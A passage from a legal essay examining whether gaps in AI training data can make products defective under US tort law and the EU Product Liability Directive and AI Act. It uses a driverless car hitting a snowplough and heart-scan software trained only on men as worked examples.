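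Hindsight also makes the extra data look cheaper than they were. After the crash, the developer knows that ploughs were the problem. Beforehand, it might have had a list of 500 possible gaps, and fixing them all at $3 million each would have cost $1.5 billion. It would be fairer to compare the cost of a reasonable search for gaps with the harm from all the gaps that the search would have found.

### Was the failure foreseeable?

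The Third Restatement counts only foreseeable risks against a design, and foreseeability also limits negligence claims. A developer can argue that nobody could have predicted a plough with an unusual pattern of lights, parked at that angle in that weather. The claimant can reply that every model has gaps and that some unfamiliar object was bound to appear. American courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. This rule helps the claimant, but courts still have to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm.

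Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, defends the broader description. She argues that courts should treat AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable", because developers know that their systems will do surprising things even if they can't say which. Ordinary people don't know this and tend to assume that a system reasons like a human if it sounds like one. Rane gives the example of a car that fails to recognise a jaywalker. Its training might have lacked jaywalkers altogether, or only red-headed ones, and she asks whether the company should escape liability because it hadn't anticipated that particular gap.

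Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour to be less predictable than human behaviour unless the developer shows otherwise. A developer could do so by publishing detailed studies of how its system behaves, or by having independent testers test it on a representative sample of real uses. Courts would also ask who supplied the test data and whether the developer hid bad results. Rane wants to reward developers for looking for dangers, because at present a company may be better off not knowing about them.

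Rane calls AI behaviour "out-of-distribution" when it differs from what people would do, whether or not the input was missing from training. Her presumption would therefore cover many failures unrelated to training gaps. Her real-life example is the 2018 Uber crash. She considers its precise cause unclear and blames what the system learned from data, but the NTSB described a tracking flaw that engineers could have found without any theory of unpredictable learning.

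Representative testing would probably miss the gap too. At the earlier rate of one scene in 200,000, a representative sample of 10,000 scenes has about a 5% chance of containing a parked plough, so a developer could honestly pass Rane's test without learning how its system handles one. Rane also presumes that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people unless its developer justifies this. That would put the burden on developers of driverless cars even if the cars crash less often than human drivers.

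Tschider, who wrote before Rane, is more doubtful that courts can solve the problem by adapting existing doctrines. She argues that negligence and product liability rules obscure where an AI fault began and make victims less likely to recover anything. Companies can blame the person who was supposed to supervise the system, even though that person often can't understand it well enough to intervene. Tschider therefore proposes legislation that would shift liability to the people who design, train and test AI. Blaming the supervisor doesn't always protect the company, however. In *Benavides*, the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver but still held the company partly liable.

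In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, argues that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an AI agent harms others, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate way to assess that harm. Under negligence, a careful developer might owe nothing for a failure that was bound to happen to someone.

Foreseeing a class of failures mainly justifies precautions against the class as a whole. A developer that expects its car to encounter unfamiliar vehicles has a reason to search for training gaps, restrict where the car drives and make it slow down when unsure, but not yet a reason to photograph ploughs in particular. A Good–Turing estimate could make the general risk hard to deny, because a company that calculates that 1.5% of future requests will be of a new kind can't claim that new kinds are unforeseeable.

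Specific warnings can also make a particular failure foreseeable. Before McGee's crash, federal investigators had recommended that carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's own records showed 23 "strikeouts", or penalties for inattention, in the three months McGee had owned the car. Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a manufacturers' association objected to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving. This objection is stronger for a single unexpected act than for behaviour the company had already recorded many times.

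### Proving that the gap caused the harm

A claimant has to connect the missing data to the injury, which normally requires expert testimony. In a New York case, a woman claimed that a faulty Tesla touchscreen had made her lose control of her car. The judge dismissed the case because she offered no expert testimony, which the court considered necessary for claims about complex vehicle software (Insurance Journal, 2026).

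The expert will need the developer's records. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, within limits of cost and proportionality. For a training gap, the most useful documents would be the data specification, counts of the relevant scenes, test results, past complaints, and the exact version of the model. Developers often object that these are trade secrets, but judges can restrict access to the lawyers and experts.

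The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida did not require the experts in *Benavides* to rule out every other cause. The experts conceded that the driver, McGee, might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. One expert, Moore, could still testify that McGee would probably have paid more attention without Autopilot. But Judge Bloom excluded Moore's opinion that Tesla had taken a significant risk by releasing "beta" software, because he had not explained why beta software was more dangerous. An expert who says only that a dataset was incomplete could have the same problem. The expert would have to identify the missing scenes and explain why including them would probably have changed the outcome.

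A retraining experiment can provide that explanation. In civil cases, the claimant generally has to show that something is more likely than not. Suppose the original car misses 40% of staged ploughs, and a version retrained with plough scenes misses 4%. Even if the original also misses every scene that the retrained version misses, the extra data fixed at least

(40% − 4%) / 40% = 90%

of the original's failures. If the crash was a typical failure, the missing data probably caused it. If the retrained version still missed 25%, the guaranteed share would be only 37.5%, which is not enough on its own. The expert should train several copies with different random seeds and also test them on the recording of the crash itself.

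Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair the developer made after the injury to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The claimant can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denies this. California has a similar rule, but its courts don't apply it to strict liability claims. The federal rule doesn't cover a recall made before the injury, so it wouldn't exclude Waymo's recall from a case about a later crash. The claimant would still have to show that the fault behind the recall caused that crash.

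Courts may also exclude evidence of other accidents. In *Benavides*, Tesla persuaded the court to exclude much of it, according to WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants. A claimant alleging a training gap would have to show that the earlier accidents involved the same kind of unfamiliar scene. A general list of the system's failures would be much less convincing.

### New legislation

Some legislatures have started to change these rules. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so a developer can argue that the training gap was unforeseeable. In Florida, a bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026.

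The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. That would largely settle the question that *Garcia* did not fully resolve. More recently, several senators from both parties called for companies that make or use advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models or agents go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

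## Training gaps as product defects in European Union law

European courts will soon face the question of whether a training gap can make a product defective, which American courts have left open. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces product liability rules from 1985 and, like them, imposes strict liability on manufacturers. Much of its reasoning about AI is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and help courts interpret them. No court has ruled on the directive yet, so its effect on training gaps has to be inferred from the wording.

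### Which products it covers

The directive defines software as a product, whether customers run it on a device or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. This rules out the argument in *Garcia* that an app is a service. However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book. A chatbot's developer could argue that harmful advice is only information, and the claimant could answer that the harm came from running the software.

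The new rules apply to products that companies first supply in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the old rules cover products supplied before that date, so neither set covered products supplied on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. For example, a car sold in 2025 could come under the new rules if an update in 2027 turned its driver assistance into self-driving.

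Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are likely to be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished this and 12 more states as having drafts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished and reported no significant progress in 13 states, including France and Spain. Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania, because it gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

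### What makes a product defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, much as in the American consumer-expectations test. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

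Suppose a company sells software that looks for heart failure in scans of adults, but trained it only on men. If the software reads women's scans just as accurately, the training gap has not made it unsafe. The software could also be defective without a training gap, for example if it was trained on scans of thousands of women and still missed their heart failure. A claimant therefore doesn't have to prove a training gap, but a gap can help explain why the software failed.

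Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they lose concentration. A warning cannot make a defective product safe. Stating in the manual that the software had not been tested on women would probably not protect the company if doctors were likely to use it on women anyway. The company would have a much better defence if the software rejected women's scans.

The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This clearly covers software that keeps learning from patients' scans. It may not cover a model that stopped learning before sale and then receives an unfamiliar input, because the passage is about learning after sale.

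Releasing a better version later does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A court can take a recall into account, but a recall does not create a presumption of defect. For especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a model has the same training gap, so one successful claim could help many others if courts treat a software version as a series.

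### A claim step by step

Suppose the company first sold the heart software in January 2027 and a clinic used it on a patient called Anna. The software missed her early heart failure, and the delay in treatment left her with permanent damage. She has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive covers Anna's injury, along with medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. As in American law, it generally doesn't cover financial losses on their own. A contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Anna can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

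She first needs enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her medical records and a study showing that the software does worse on women. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile existing information into a new document, such as a count of men and women in the training data. She probably could not make the company retrain the model with women's scans, because that would produce new evidence rather than organise what the company already has.

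She can then try to use one of four presumptions. The table compares her claim with a claim about the driverless car that hits a parked snowplough.

| Ground for the presumption | Anna's scan | The snowplough |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | Applies if it withholds the count of men and women | Applies if it withholds its records of plough scenes |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Possible under medical device rules | Possible under vehicle safety rules |
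| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Unlikely, since even good software misses some patients | Plausible if the plough was in plain view |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Probably her best option | Available if the malfunction isn't obvious |

The first three grounds lead the court to presume a defect. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The fourth ground can lead the court to presume a defect, causation or both. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that Anna's scan was too blurred for any software to read.

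The fourth ground fits machine learning best. The recitals list machine learning as an example of technical complexity, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. Anna has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that it is.

The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misses 30% of women with early heart failure and 10% of men, and that training on women would have reduced their rate to 10%. By the same calculation as for the retrained car, the software would then have diagnosed at least (30% − 10%) / 30% ≈ 67% of the women it missed. That might fall short of the high degree of probability that national courts often require, but it could well count as likely. If the software missed only 15% of women, the figure would be 33%, and Anna would have a much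 weaker case. In either case, a link to her injury also requires that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage.

The Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the fourth ground easier to use by leaving out the word "excessive", though Reed Smith notes that the directive doesn't expressly allow this. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the presumptions could significantly erode the principle that the claimant must prove the case.

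In the United States, Anna would normally have to prove that the product was more likely than not defective and that the defect more likely than not caused her harm, with no general presumption to help her when the technology is complex. In many states she would also have to propose a safer design. But she would usually have better access to evidence, because discovery lets her lawyers question the company's engineers under oath before trial. American courts also sometimes infer a defect from a malfunction, so the difference would be smaller in the snowplough case. The European rules probably favour a claimant who can show that something went wrong but can't afford to reconstruct why.

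### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence would almost certainly fail against Anna, because the company could have counted the women in its training data without any new science.

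The snowplough is a harder case because developers knew that systems could miss unfamiliar vehicles, but perhaps not that they would miss a snowplough. The same problem arises in the American debate over foreseeability.

The manufacturer can argue that the defence concerns the specific defect, as Eversheds Sutherland also describes it. Unfamiliar scenes are practically endless, and no known method can test them all. If knowing that models have gaps were enough to rule out the defence, it might never protect a machine-learning product, even though legislators kept it when they extended the directive to software.

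The claimant can reply that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it doesn't apply to a known risk that is hard to detect in a particular case. In 2001, the High Court in London took this view of the 1985 version of the defence in *A v National Blood Authority*. Patients had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donations were infected, but for part of the period no test could identify which ones. The court rejected the defence because the risk was known. The judgment doesn't bind EU courts, and the manufacturer could object that "some unfamiliar vehicle" is much vaguer than infection with a particular virus.

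The claimant's argument seems stronger when the class is narrow enough to test, such as large vehicles parked on the road at night. A few staged scenes would have revealed the failure, and the defence depends on whether the failure could have been discovered, not on whether the company looked for it. The manufacturer may do better by arguing that the car wasn't defective, because the public can't expect it to handle every extremely rare scene.

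The outcome could also depend on the country, because member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Updates within the maker's control

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They can't do so if the cause was within their control and was either software or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it. In a case like Waymo's school-bus recall, where a new release introduced the fault, a manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that the earlier version was safe.

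A training gap can also appear without any change to the product. Suppose a new kind of delivery robot becomes common in 2029 and a car sold in 2027 fails to recognise it. If the manufacturer can still update the car, a claimant could argue that the missing update made it defective. The manufacturer could reply that the recitals discuss missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity and state that the directive creates no duty to supply updates. However, the article itself covers any update "necessary to maintain safety". The manufacturer would have a much better defence if it had supplied an update that the owner did not install.

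Control over updates also weakens the development-risk defence. The article refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it. A manufacturer could read this as a choice between the two, but one recital mentions only the period of control. Under the recital's wording, a study published in 2029 could defeat the defence in a case about a crash in 2030. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market. A substantial modification restarts this period, but an ordinary update does not.

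### Data duties under the AI Act

The second presumption, for breaking a mandatory safety rule, could become more useful once the data requirements of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the people and setting the system is meant for. Developers must identify data gaps that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

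Article 10 sets no minimum number of examples. Whether the data is sufficient depends on the software's intended purpose, which plays much the same role as the operating domain. Heart software whose data included no women would almost certainly breach Article 10 if it were intended for all adults, but not for that reason if it were intended only for men. As with the snowplough, data that matched real frequencies could still contain too few cases of a rare condition to learn from.

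Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Because Article 15 concerns how the system performs, a claimant can use it even if the training data covered her situation but the model failed to learn from that data.

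*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Anna's software, first sold in January 2027, could therefore remain exempt for years.

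Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to cars. EU vehicle rules are supposed to add corresponding requirements later. Until they do, someone injured in the snowplough crash can't rely on a breach of Article 10. Even for medical devices, the European Commission can limit these duties where device rules already give equal or better protection.

Suppose instead that the company first sells the heart software in 2029 and must comply with Article 10. Anna could show that the data contained no women and ask the court to presume a defect. She would also have to show that Article 10 is a product safety requirement meant to protect against her kind of injury. She could cite the recitals of the 2026 regulation in support, since they explain that the high-risk requirements address problems such as unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. The company could argue that Article 10 regulates how developers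 handle data rather than how safe the product is. The Council of the European Union (2024) raised a similar question about another proposed liability law, asking whether the AI Act's duty to train staff was directly intended to protect claimants from damage.

Complying with the AI Act would not automatically protect the company. Under the directive, compliance with a legal requirement excuses a manufacturer only if that compliance caused the defect.

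### What remains under national fault law

The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people prove claims based on carelessness. It included disclosure rules for high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. According to a Council of the European Union document, without the directive victims could face high upfront costs and longer proceedings, and national courts might adapt existing rules case by case. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

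Claims against people and organisations that use AI therefore still fall mainly under national law. If Anna's clinic knew that the software performed poorly on women and used it anyway, she could sue the clinic for negligence, but she could not use the directive's presumptions. National law also governs claims for discrimination and purely financial losses, so a company that rejected applicants because of a training gap in its recruitment software might face a claim even though nobody suffered an injury that the directive covers.

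Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* who argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not put the product on the market or into service. If an unreleased AI agent damaged someone's property during a test, the victim might therefore have to prove carelessness under national law.
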